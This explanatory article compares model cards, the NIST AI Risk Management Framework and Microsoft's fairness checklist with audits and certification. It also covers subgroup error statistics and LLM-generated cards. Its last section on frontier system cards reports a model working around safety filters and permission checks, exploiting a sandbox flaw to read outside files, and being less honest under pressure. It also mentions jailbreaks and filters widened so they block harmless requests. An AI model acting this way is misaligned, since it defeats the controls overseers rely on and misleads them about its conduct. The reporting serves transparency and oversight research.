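# Model cards, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and Microsoft's fairness checklist as evaluation templates

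## How a documentation template differs from an audit and a certificate

A documentation template is a fixed set of headings or questions that an organisation fills in about its own AI system or practices. Three are especially well known. Researchers at Google proposed the model card, a short document that developers publish with a trained model to state its intended uses, test results and limits. Microsoft published the AI Fairness Checklist, a list of actions for development teams arranged by stage of a system's life. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary list of outcomes under four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

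An organisation completes each of these three templates for itself, and none of them requires the outside check that audits and certificates exist to provide. A model card is written by the developer, though it may resemble an inspector's report when it has standard headings, tables of test results and a well-known company's name.

### Where the templates came from

The templates responded to faults that people found only after companies had put their models to use. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2019), the Google paper that introduced the model card, recounts how the MIT graduate student Joy Buolamwini discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Documentation for public models, where it existed, did little to help users foresee such errors. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern et al., 2018) cites Buolamwini's later measurements,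 in which three commercial gender classifiers were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on as many as 33% of darker-skinned women. The paper proposes a datasheet for datasets, the collections of examples from which developers train and test models. The idea comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply every component with a datasheet of its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses.

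IBM researchers followed in August 2018 with *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), which proposed a document for the finished AI service that a customer buys, since a service may combine many models and may be unsafe even when each component is safe. Google's model card came next, then Microsoft's checklist in 2020. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* originated instead in a federal law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (NIST, 2025). NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023 after working for 18 months with more than 240 organisations, and is now revising it.

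### Disclosure, self-assessment, audit and certification

Arnold and colleagues modelled the FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states in writing that its own product meets a standard. Industries from telecommunications to transport use such declarations, and the international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) sets out the vocabulary for them. It defines a "specified requirement" as a stated need or expectation, which may be detailed or general, and it sorts checks by who carries them out. A first-party check is done by the organisation that provides the product, a second-party check by a buyer or a regulator acting for users, and a third-party check by someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

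Three questions separate the kinds of statement that a reader may meet.

| | Who makes the statement? | Against what requirement? | Who checks it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer | None | Nobody, unless a reader can |
| Self-assessment | The organisation that builds or uses the system | A list or standard that it has adopted | The same organisation |
| Audit | Examiners independent of the builders | Requirements fixed before the work starts | The examiners, from evidence |
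| Certification | An authorised body | A stated set of requirements | The certifier, often by way of an audit |

Suppose a company that sells speech transcription software reports that the software gets 6% of words wrong. The company has made a disclosure. Readers have to decide for themselves whether 6% is good enough, and they have only the company's word for the figure.

If the company also requires an error rate below 10% for every accent it tests, and concludes that the software passes, it has made a self-assessment. The software now has a requirement to meet, but the company chose it and judged its own result. A supplier's declaration is a formal self-assessment. According to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), industries generally accept such a declaration when a product that falls short would do little harm, when there are suitable penalties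 for selling it, or when somebody can take it off the market. Children's products don't meet the first of these conditions, and the US consumer safety regulator calls for independent laboratory testing of them.

In an audit, people independent of those who built the system would examine the recordings, run or inspect the tests, and compare the results with the 10% rule. ISO/IEC class a consultant whom the company controls as a first party, so hiring an outsider is not enough to make the work independent. Auditors also need access to non-public information, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for examining the companies that build the most capable models, includes in its definition. It argues that public statements rarely show the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Its list of possible evidence includes test logs, internal reports,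 board minutes and interviews with staff.

The same proposal warns against checking only a company's own claims. A company could truthfully say that it "thought about safety" before release, and an auditor who confirmed this would learn almost nothing about whether the system is safe. Auditors therefore need an outside standard as well as the company's account.

Certification adds a formal statement from an authorised body that the thing examined meets stated requirements. Carnahan and Phelps separate this step from gathering evidence, since a laboratory can report test results without vouching for the product. They add that, unlike a one-off report, certification may involve repeated checks, called surveillance, and an accreditation body may examine whether the certifier is competent. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a 2025 standard called ISO/IEC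 42006 now specifies who may audit and certify AI management systems, which are an organisation's procedures for running its AI work. Even a sound certificate covers only what its standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot that passes a standard for the electrical safety of its cord while its heating element goes unexamined.

Writers on AI use these words less strictly. ISO/IEC count internal audits as audits, and so do many AI researchers, provided that the examiners are outside the product team. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) prefers "assurance" for a broad review of both process and technology, partly because "audit" suggests punishment after a failure. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI components joined into larger systems, set three conditions for an audit: an independent auditor,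 systematic use of a standard or certification, and an examination of the whole system. Fewer than 5% of the studies cited an established standard or certification, perhaps partly because more than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. The review still concluded that the work resembled evaluation more than formal auditing.

### Where the three templates fit

Mitchell and colleagues write that model cards "serve to disclose information" about a trained model, and they ask developers to report how well the model works for different groups of people. They set no pass mark, so a developer could report very poor results for one group and still fill in the card properly. Readers would still benefit from knowing those results. Developers can also tailor the sections to the model and its audience, so two complete cards may cover different topics.

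A development team using Microsoft's checklist works through a list of actions and assesses its own progress, with no outside examiner. The list gives the team something to measure itself against, which a developer writing a model card does not have, but it gives outsiders no way to check the team's judgement.

The AI RMF is guidance on managing risk, and it deals mainly with how an organisation works. A company can follow it without publishing anything about a particular model. If the company reports how closely its practices match the framework, that report is a self-assessment. An examination of those practices against the framework may be an audit if outsiders carry it out with access to the evidence.

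Governments also rely on self-assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on assessing AI and found that 90 provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions allow either and are counted in both figures. Independent assessors usually became involved at certification or conformity assessment, after developers had made most of their design decisions. Most of Britain's AI Risk Management Toolkit, which the government published in September 2026 for public-sector AI, also requires no auditor.

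### What "voluntary" and "proprietary" mean

The OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, describes the AI RMF as non-binding and open to adaptation by each organisation. NIST also publishes a companion Playbook of suggested actions and tells organisations that they may borrow "as many – or as few" as apply to them. Two companies that both say they "use the AI RMF" may therefore have done very different amounts of work.

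A voluntary framework can become binding if a legislature writes it into law or a customer puts it into a contract, but the duty then comes from the law or the contract. Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to begin as voluntary documents so that suppliers and customers could settle the contents, but they thought competition and peer pressure might make FactSheets a requirement in practice, as with energy labels on appliances. They expected third-party certification to follow, if at all, mainly for the services with the most at stake. They favored waiting because compulsory outside checks on immature requirements could hold back a young industry.

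The templates are open, so any organisation can copy the headings of a model card or the items in Microsoft's checklist without paying Google or Microsoft. The evidence behind a completed template usually stays private, such as the training data, the test records and the internal discussions about what to publish. Mitchell and colleagues say that developers need not "reveal proprietary training techniques" in the section on a model's basic details. For FactSheets, Arnold and colleagues list "Proprietary" among the valid answers to questions about a service and its purpose, so a supplier can formally answer such a question without disclosing the information.

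The issuer also controls the wording. Arnold and colleagues recognised that a supplier might pick metrics and test conditions that favour its service. They proposed standardising both precisely enough for customers to reproduce the results, so that suppliers would not have to pay for third-party testing. Their sample questions include whether a third party has tested the service and how one could do so. Full answers make a later audit easier, but the supplier still writes them.

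Companies' caution can affect what a documentation template asks. While drafting the datasheet, Gebru and colleagues tested their questions with product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them through the document. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones, so that nobody filling in a datasheet would have to make a legal judgement. This probably made teams more willing to answer, but it left readers to judge compliance themselves. The researchers state that datasheets are not meant as "verification or proof" of what a dataset contains.

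### What auditors say about the available tools

Auditors use templates in their own work. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of audit tools, found many for setting standards and few for some other stages of an audit. The researchers collected 390 tools between August 2022 and September 2023, counting anything from software to a written framework, and sorted them by seven audit stages. They also held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and news organisations.

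About half of the tools help people to set or manage standards. The paper's table gives 194 and its text 184, a discrepancy that does not alter the picture. Model cards appear in this group as documentation and Microsoft's checklist as self-assessment. The group also holds 75 statements of principle and 41 checklists or similar procedures, but only 6 methods for setting standards together with the people whom a system affects. Another 126 tools, by the table's count, measure or explain how a model performs. Only 45 help auditors to discover harms in the first place, and just 2 help them to communicate their results. (The stage totals add up to more than 390, so some tools evidently count more than once.)

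Many standards were available, but they were still hard to use. Some practitioners found the checklists and statements of principle too vague to tell them what to do with a particular system. Others found that assessment templates focused too much on fairness. A list can have both problems if it is general enough for every kind of AI system but asks about only one kind of harm. An auditor from a civil society group wanted guidance on "the non-fairness components of an audit". A government practitioner described combining separate open-source tools to cover explainability, privacy and transparency, which requires the expertise to know what to look for.

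One interviewee at a large technology company was more forgiving, saying that "a template or a checklist is not the right answer" but that many organisations have no idea where to begin, and a tool with a framework such as NIST's built in gives them a start. Ojewale and colleagues credit Microsoft with designing its checklist together with practitioners, which few other standard-setters had clearly done. They note that the AI RMF covers much more than fairness, including safety, security and privacy, but judge its guidance on specific evaluation techniques "fairly broad".

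The interviews are better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are. The researchers found participants through their professional contacts and referrals, 22 of the 27 interviews were with people in North America, and the searches for tools were in English. The collection also closed only eight months after NIST released the AI RMF.

One of the auditors' main complaints was poor access to evidence, which better templates would not have solved. One auditor said that companies usually let in only "the people who are willing to say nice things" about their technology. Others reported that companies often omitted or only partly disclosed how they had sampled their data, which model version was in use and which metrics they had chosen, even though datasheets and model cards already have places for all of these.

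## What a model card records and how its subgroup tests work

Mitchell and colleagues posted their proposal for model cards online in 2018 and published it in January 2019. The proposed card is one or two pages long and has nine sections. They wrote sample cards for a program that detects smiles in photographs and a program that scores online comments for toxicity. The table lists each section, the question it helps a reader answer, and its entry on the smile detector's card.

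| Section | Question for the reader | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Who built the model, when, and which version is this? | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended Use | What is it for, and what should nobody use it for? | Adding cartoon smiles, finding smiling photos, describing pictures to blind people; not for judging emotions |
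| Factors | Which groups, equipment or surroundings could affect its performance? | Gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lighting and humidity; only gender and age tested |
| Metrics | How did the developers measure errors, and why in that way? | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation Data | What did they test it on? | The test portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs |
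| Training Data | What did the model learn from? | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative Analyses | How well did it perform for each group? | Error rates by gender, by age and by both together |
| Ethical Considerations | Which risks did the developers consider? | The photographs show public figures, and the researchers inferred nothing new about them |
| Caveats and Recommendations | What remains untested? | Race and skin type; gender appears only as male or not male |

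The Intended Use section also lists uses that a buyer might try but should avoid. The idea came from warning labels on food and toys. One of the paper's examples is a text model that is unsuitable for very short passages.

In the Factors section, developers list the factors they expect to affect performance and the ones they tested, and explain any difference. The smile detector's card shows that the researchers thought skin type might matter but did not test it, because no public collection of smiling faces had labels for it.

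The proposal is stricter about test data than about training data. Test data should include public datasets, which others can use to repeat the tests, and difficult cases as well as typical ones. A model meant for one workplace, for example, could also be tested on children, elderly people and others who rarely appear there. If the training data is proprietary or covered by a non-disclosure agreement, developers need only report basic facts about it, such as how the examples are distributed across groups.

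### Disaggregated evaluation in the two sample cards

In Quantitative Analyses, the most demanding section, developers report a disaggregated evaluation, which means separate test results for each group of people or each condition. The conditions include equipment and surroundings, since a face detector may do worse with a different lens, in low light or in humid air. The US Food and Drug Administration set a precedent in 1998, when it began to require clinical trial results broken down by age, race and gender.

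Mitchell and colleagues ask for "unitary" results, which cover one characteristic at a time, and "intersectional" results, which cover combinations. They illustrate the difference with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were male factory workers, so figures for sex or race alone did not show that Black women were excluded.

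The smile detector's card lists four error rates. The false negative rate is the share of real smiles that the model misses, and the false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that it labels as smiling. The false discovery rate is the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of "not smiling" labels that are wrong. All four were between 4% and 14% overall. When the model labelled older men as smiling, it was wrong much more often than it was for other groups. It also missed a larger share of real smiles among men in general.

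Based on these results, the researchers suggested that the model might suit an app that picks out "fun moments" from a photo collection but might not suit a diverse audience. Further training on pictures of older men could make its errors more even across groups.

People can reasonably disagree about which error matters most. The operator of a surveillance system may worry about missed faces, while the people under surveillance may worry more about false matches. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend listing all four rates and stating which ones the developers prioritized. Some mathematical definitions of fairness also mean that particular rates are equal across groups. Equality of opportunity, for example, means equal false negative rates.

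The second sample card covers two versions of a toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, a Google unit. Its groups are identity terms that appear in comments, such as "gay" or "lesbian", not the people who write them. Real comments are often more abusive toward some groups than others, so the test used artificial sentences in which each term appeared in both toxic and harmless statements. The researchers measured how well the model's scores separated the two kinds of statement for each term. Version 1 did badly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and version 5 performed much more evenly.

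Some users had already found this fault in version 1. Mitchell and colleagues argue that teams might catch such biases earlier by writing a card for every launch, and that teams should update the card with each release. They also warn that their artificial sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments. The test could not show, for instance, whether the classifier gives higher toxicity scores to comments written in a particular dialect.

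### What subgroup results reveal and where small samples defeat them

In an invented example, a hospital tests a disease-detection system on 1,000 patients who have the disease. Group A has 900 of these patients, and the system misses 45 of them, or 5%. Group B has the other 100, and the system misses 30 of them, or 30%. Overall, the system misses 75 of the 1,000 patients, or 7.5%.

The pooled rate is close to group A's because nine in ten patients belong to group A. It is a correct average for this mix of patients, but it would mislead a patient in group B or a hospital that serves a different population. If half the patients belonged to group B, the same system would miss 17.5% of cases.

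Each of these rates is an estimate, since another sample of patients would have given somewhat different numbers. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. For a miss rate *p* measured on *n* cases, a common approximation is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For group B, *p* is 0.30 and *n* is 100. The square root is about 0.046 and the margin is about 9 percentage points, so the interval is about 21% to 39%.

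| | True cases | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 75 | 7.5% | 5.9% to 9.1% |
| Group A | 900 | 45 | 5% | 3.6% to 6.4% |
| Group B | 100 | 30 | 30% | 21% to 39% |
| One age band within group B | 20 | 6 | 30% | 10% to 50% |

The lower end of group B's interval is more than three times the upper end of group A's, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital could not have seen this important difference from the pooled rate alone.

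Now suppose that the hospital divides group B into five age bands of 20 patients each, and the system misses 6 patients in the oldest band. The miss rate is again 30%, but the interval runs from about 10% to 50%. These patients probably fare worse than group A, but the hospital cannot tell whether the system misses one in ten of them or half. (The formula is rough for so few cases. A more reliable one, the Wilson interval, gives about 15% to 52%.)

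Small samples can also hide a problem. If the true miss rate in one band were 10%, twice that of group A, the system would still miss no more than one of the 20 patients about 39% of the time, and the band would look no worse than group A. Even a perfect result is weak evidence, because a system with a true miss rate of 14% would catch all 20 patients about one time in twenty. To narrow the margin around a 30% miss rate to five percentage points, the hospital would need about 320 true cases in the subgroup. If one person in ten has the disease, the hospital would have to test about 3,200 people from that subgroup.

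Intersectional subgroups have even smaller samples, because each added characteristic divides the data again. If a model card reports 95% confidence intervals for 20 subgroups, about one interval will miss the true rate by chance, so an alarming result for a single small group may need a second test.

Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to give confidence intervals where possible, especially for disaggregated results. They calculated the smile detector's intervals by bootstrap resampling, which redraws the test set many times and measures how much the error rates vary. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) examined 48 long cards for popular models on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models. They found no information on variation or uncertainty in 34 of the cards and no intersectional results in 44.

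Some gaps probably reflect a change in the technology. 45 of the 48 cards list no decision threshold, the score at which a classifier switches from "no" to "yes". Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card's sections around classifiers, and a model that writes text usually has no such threshold.

Developers can test only the groups they can identify in the data. The people who labelled CelebA judged gender and age from appearance, which may not match how the celebrities describe themselves. Mitchell and colleagues prefer labels people chose for themselves, or labels clearly marked as somebody else's perception. They admit it isn't always clear whether a dataset should have race or gender labels at all.

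### How Hugging Face turned the card into a file

On Hugging Face, a model card is a text file called README.md, stored with the model. According to *Model Cards*, part of the site's documentation, the file starts with metadata in YAML, a format of labelled lines, such as "license: mit", that software can read. The rest is text for human readers.

The site uses the metadata to filter searches, display the licence and link to the training datasets. An author who has adapted someone else's model can name the original, so that readers can consult both cards. An author can also link an old version to a newer one. Many software libraries add metadata automatically when a developer uploads a model, so a card may exist before anyone has described the model's limits.

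Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, a chapter of its online course, tells authors that they can publish a model without a card and need not include every section, though it encourages them to fill in as many as they can. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* labels several parts "optional", including the training procedure, the technical specifications and an assessment of societal impact. Authors can also leave out "Bias, Risks, and Limitations", although the template does not label it optional.

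The template's instructions describe three roles, each with different knowledge, for completing a full card. A developer supplies the training details and test results. A "sociotechnic", who might be a lawyer, an ethicist or a rights advocate, writes about bias and risks. A project organiser describes the model and its uses and acts as the contact for updates. One person may fill all three roles, and a hobbyist who shares a model will often have to.

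Hugging Face kept disaggregated evaluation in the template, which recommends separate results by task, domain and population subgroup. According to the same passage, authors most commonly use the section for aggregate scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. In Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* (2022), Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors hope that a single card can serve developers, students, policymakers and the people whom a model affects, though they recognise that this is difficult.

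### Prompting authors for what is missing

A model card can have text under the right headings and still be of little use. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, found a card that described its model only as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is a widely used type of language model). Readers could guess that it worked on Dutch text, but not whether it suited news, reviews or transcribed speech. On another card, a company wrote that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of the model. It did not say which data it had left out or whether it had tested the result. A model can perform unequally across groups even if it never receives group labels.

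The same researchers praised Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that finds people, bags and faces in images. Nvidia listed cases in which the model might fail, such as objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden and photographs taken in the dark. A buyer can compare such a list with the conditions where the cameras will be installed.

Bhat and colleagues believed that model card authors treated documentation as an afterthought, so they built a tool called DocML to make it part of model development. DocML adds a panel to JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write code and notes side by side. The panel shows the sections of a model card, with a short description of each and links to good examples. Authors can connect a section to the code it describes, which makes it easier to check one against the other. When they export the card, DocML warns them about any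 empty sections.

The researchers tested DocML on 16 people with experience of building models, of whom eight used it and eight did not. Each participant received an incomplete card that contradicted the accompanying code in three places, and spent about 20 minutes on each of two tasks. Three of the eight DocML users added ethical considerations, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity, while nobody in the other group did. Participants without DocML wrote mostly about performance.

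DocML did not make people better at finding errors. Its users corrected nine of their 24 contradictions, while the other group corrected ten of 24. The difference on ethics, three people against none, is also small enough to be chance. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that they could not properly study the effect of the prompts in a laboratory, because they had just reminded both groups about model cards. A long trial in a working team would be a better test, but they judged it infeasible while so few developers used model cards.

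### Generating cards with language models

Researchers have since tried using language models to do much of the writing. Toma and colleagues built MCTidy, which rearranges an existing card under standard headings, and MCGenie, which writes a new card from the files published with a model. They tested both on the 48 Hugging Face cards they had chosen from those of the site's 1,000 most popular models, partly for their length and detail.

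MCTidy gives a language model the original card and a template based on the nine sections, and tells it to move the text without adding anything. To check the results, the researchers broke each original card into separate facts, typically 69 per card. The median rearranged card kept 93.8% of its facts, and the worst kept 47.9%. MCTidy put material under the wrong heading in 1.9% of subsections.

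It added or distorted information in about 10% of subsections, most often in those on intended users and ethical considerations. On many cards it added intended users, such as businesses and educators, that the authors had not mentioned. On ten cards it copied the template's own description of the ethics section as if it were content. For one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it added broad claims about safety practices that were absent from the original card. Toma and colleagues consider such additions easy to spot and low in risk. That seems too generous for the DeepSeek card, because a buyer could mistake an invented safety practice for a real one.

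MCGenie starts with the model's configuration files, code and any associated research paper. It must cite a source for each statement and write "Insufficient information" where the files contain no answer. The researchers removed the existing cards before running it, then used a panel of language models to compare the new text with the cited files. They counted a subsection as wrong if two of the models judged it wrong.

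By this measure, 26 of the 48 generated cards contained no errors, and the other 22 each had one to three faulty subsections. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size, and about 23% were guesses the files did not support. In most of the remaining cases, the judges could not find or verify the cited file, sometimes because the researchers had removed or shortened it.

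The count of 26 probably makes MCGenie look better than it is. One of the two main judges was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the cards, and the researchers did not check the judges' accuracy verdicts by hand. Some original files also contradict each other. The research paper and configuration file for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, give different values for the same technical setting, so a generated card can cite its source correctly and still be wrong about the model.

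Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten language models on a larger scale in *MetaGAI*. They assembled 2,541 sets of documents, each with a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page. One language model picked out the relevant passages, three others drafted a reference card and two more edited the drafts. The ten models being compared then each wrote a card from the paper alone.

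The best of the ten models, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 4.55 out of 5 for the quality of the model cards it generated but left out about 21% of the fields in the reference cards. Access to the other documents made almost no difference, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the omissions to the model's difficulty in finding facts scattered through long texts. Across all ten, the cards covered more than 70% of the fields on topics such as model details but less than half of those on ethical considerations and maintenance.

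These scores also need some caution because the winning model had selected the passages for the reference cards, and one of the three judges was a larger Qwen model. Two human annotators preferred the edited reference cards to raw drafts, but their average ratings for one set were about 4.5 and 3.7 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues advise treating generated cards as drafts for human review.

Stronger language models than these are now available and may miss fewer facts, but they can't report the results of tests that nobody ran. Even with every file available, MCGenie found too little information to fill in the intersectional results for 41 of the 48 models.

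### Who chooses the tests

A more basic objection to model cards, which better writing does not answer, is that the author chooses the metrics, the groups and the test data. The developer of the invented hospital system could publish several accurate cards that give very different impressions. One could report only the pooled miss rate of 7.5%. Another could break the results down by sex, which would hide the gap between groups A and B if the two groups had the same proportion of women and the system did equally well for both sexes.

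Even if the developer reported groups A and B separately, it could make the gap look minor by choosing a different metric, such as overall accuracy. Suppose the 1,000 patients with the disease were among 10,000 people tested, one person in ten was ill in each group, and the system raised no false alarms. It would correctly classify 99.5% of the people in group A and 97% in group B. Both figures are true, but the system still misses 30% of the ill people in group B.

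The choice of test data can also make a model look better, since clear scans and typical patients produce better results than blurred scans and unusual patients. A team may mislead readers unintentionally by using the dataset it already has, which may lack the labels or difficult cases that would expose a fault.

The original proposal offers some protection against this. Mitchell and colleagues ask authors to explain why they chose their metrics, datasets and groups, and public test data allows outsiders to repeat the work. A careful reader can notice a missing reason or group, but only if they know enough about the subject to look for it.

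InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face has launched a feature that gathers benchmark scores from across its site and keeps a history of changes. According to Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist*, anyone can submit a score for any model, and the site marks it with a "community" badge. A "verified" badge means the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a standard evaluation tool.

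Verification addresses the concern that an author made up or miscopied a score. It does less to address the choice of what to measure, because the required fields are a benchmark, a task and a single value. Reporting results for separate groups would require separate tasks, and someone would first have to build a benchmark with those tasks.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or accidental, and recommended using cards alongside third-party audits, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and feedback from users. They also intended cards for models that had already passed a careful review of whether the foreseeable benefits outweighed the risks, but a developer can publish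 a card without doing that review.

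## System cards for the most capable models

Several developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, now publish system cards. These also cover safety tests and the safeguards of the product built on the model. Mitchell and colleagues meant a model card to fill one or two pages, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, is about 210 pages long. The developer still writes the document and chooses most of the tests.

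### How the card grew

Most people use a model through a product that adds a chat window, search tools, filters and the company's instructions. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a model on its own to an engine without wheels or steering. It traces the system card to Meta, which argued that risk arises throughout the path from data to model to product. Meta has published 22 such cards, mainly to explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show them.

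OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also used the name "system card" for a 60-page document from March 2023 about harm that GPT-4 might cause or assist. More than 50 outside experts had tried to make the model misbehave, a practice developers call red-teaming.

The contents list of the Fable 5.1 card shows how far the format has moved from Google's original nine sections.

| Part of the card | Pages | Subject |
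|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk tests | 31 | Help with chemical and biological weapons; automation of AI research |
| Cyber | 14 | Finding and exploiting software flaws; strength of the filters against misuse |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse of the model as an agent; malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files |
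| Alignment | 49 | Deception, evasion of monitoring, disregard of instructions |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's stated preferences and apparent distress |
| Capabilities | 40 | Benchmarks in coding, science, office work and other fields |

Tests for catastrophic risk use thresholds rather than the error rates found on a model card. Anthropic first sets each threshold as an ability that would call for stronger protection, and then judges whether the model has reached it. The lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, is the ability to give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon. The higher, CB-2, is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to make a new weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

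Test scores inform such a judgement but do not settle it. In an exercise for the next version, Mythos 5.2, 13 of the 16 participants working on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the model did not reach CB-2, but wanted to know what score would have met that threshold.

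Alignment tests check whether a model acts against its developer's intentions. While Anthropic's staff were using Mythos 5.1 internally, monitoring caught it working around safety filters and broken permission checks to finish a task. Such behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. During a test by an outside partner, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the severity of this incident as low. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's recent models. These findings are easier to believe than Anthropic's favourable results because they count against the company, but the severity rating is still Anthropic's own judgement.

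Other parts of the original model card have shrunk. Anthropic describes the training data in one paragraph, as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, without giving the size of the collection or the share of each source. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, architecture, training data and methods of the earlier Fable 5 as undisclosed. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), data and training take up about one page, while 28 pages cover whether people can detect misbehaviour by monitoring the model.

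Subgroup results, the centre of Google's proposal, are also no longer central. The Fable 5.1 card has about seven pages on bias and integrity, which cover political even-handedness, elections and a benchmark of questions about social groups. Another two pages report results in different languages. The contents list has no section on how well the model works for different groups of users. One reason is probably that a team can calculate a smile detector's few error rates for each group, while a general-purpose model does thousands of tasks for people whose age and background are unknown. A hospital or employer would still need subgroup results for its own use of the model, and would have to produce them itself.

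### What the cards of late 2026 report

Anthropic and OpenAI published each of the following cards on the day they released the models.

| Models | Card and release | Outside testers | Result that affected the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | METR and others | Greater hacking ability led Anthropic to make its filters more cautious |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Critical cyber rating led OpenAI to add protections and limit some access |
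| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | METR, UK AI Security Institute | No new restriction; the public version kept its cyber and biology safeguards |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Weaker resistance to misuse led OpenAI to change what the models refuse |

Anthropic ran most of the tests of the 5.1 models itself, and outside groups contributed less. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses dangerous AI capabilities, relied mainly on material from Anthropic for Mythos 5.1, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access.

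METR's section in the Mythos 5.2 card came with similar conditions. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic did not pay for the assessment but could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. METR judged the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers. Its observations dated from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, and it elsewhere called the snapshot it had tested "Model 3 Early". The section gives readers an outside opinion, but one based largely on Anthropic's evidence.

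Most of the results in the table changed the conditions of a release but did not stop it. The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra, which was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical, its top rating for hacking ability, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). The rating means that, with suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI isolated the model more strictly during development and began monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers' copies used tools. Before the launch, OpenAI announced that a group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity functions first.

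Anthropic responded to the hacking ability of Fable 5.1 by giving its filters a "wider safety margin", so they block some harmless requests. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the company as saying it adjusted the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests as a result, and notes that this only partly solved the problem.

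In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz attributes the decision to the model's ability to find exploitable flaws in nearly all important software, and knows of only one precedent, OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. The model's system card includes a section on how Anthropic made the release decision, which would be unusual in an ordinary model card.

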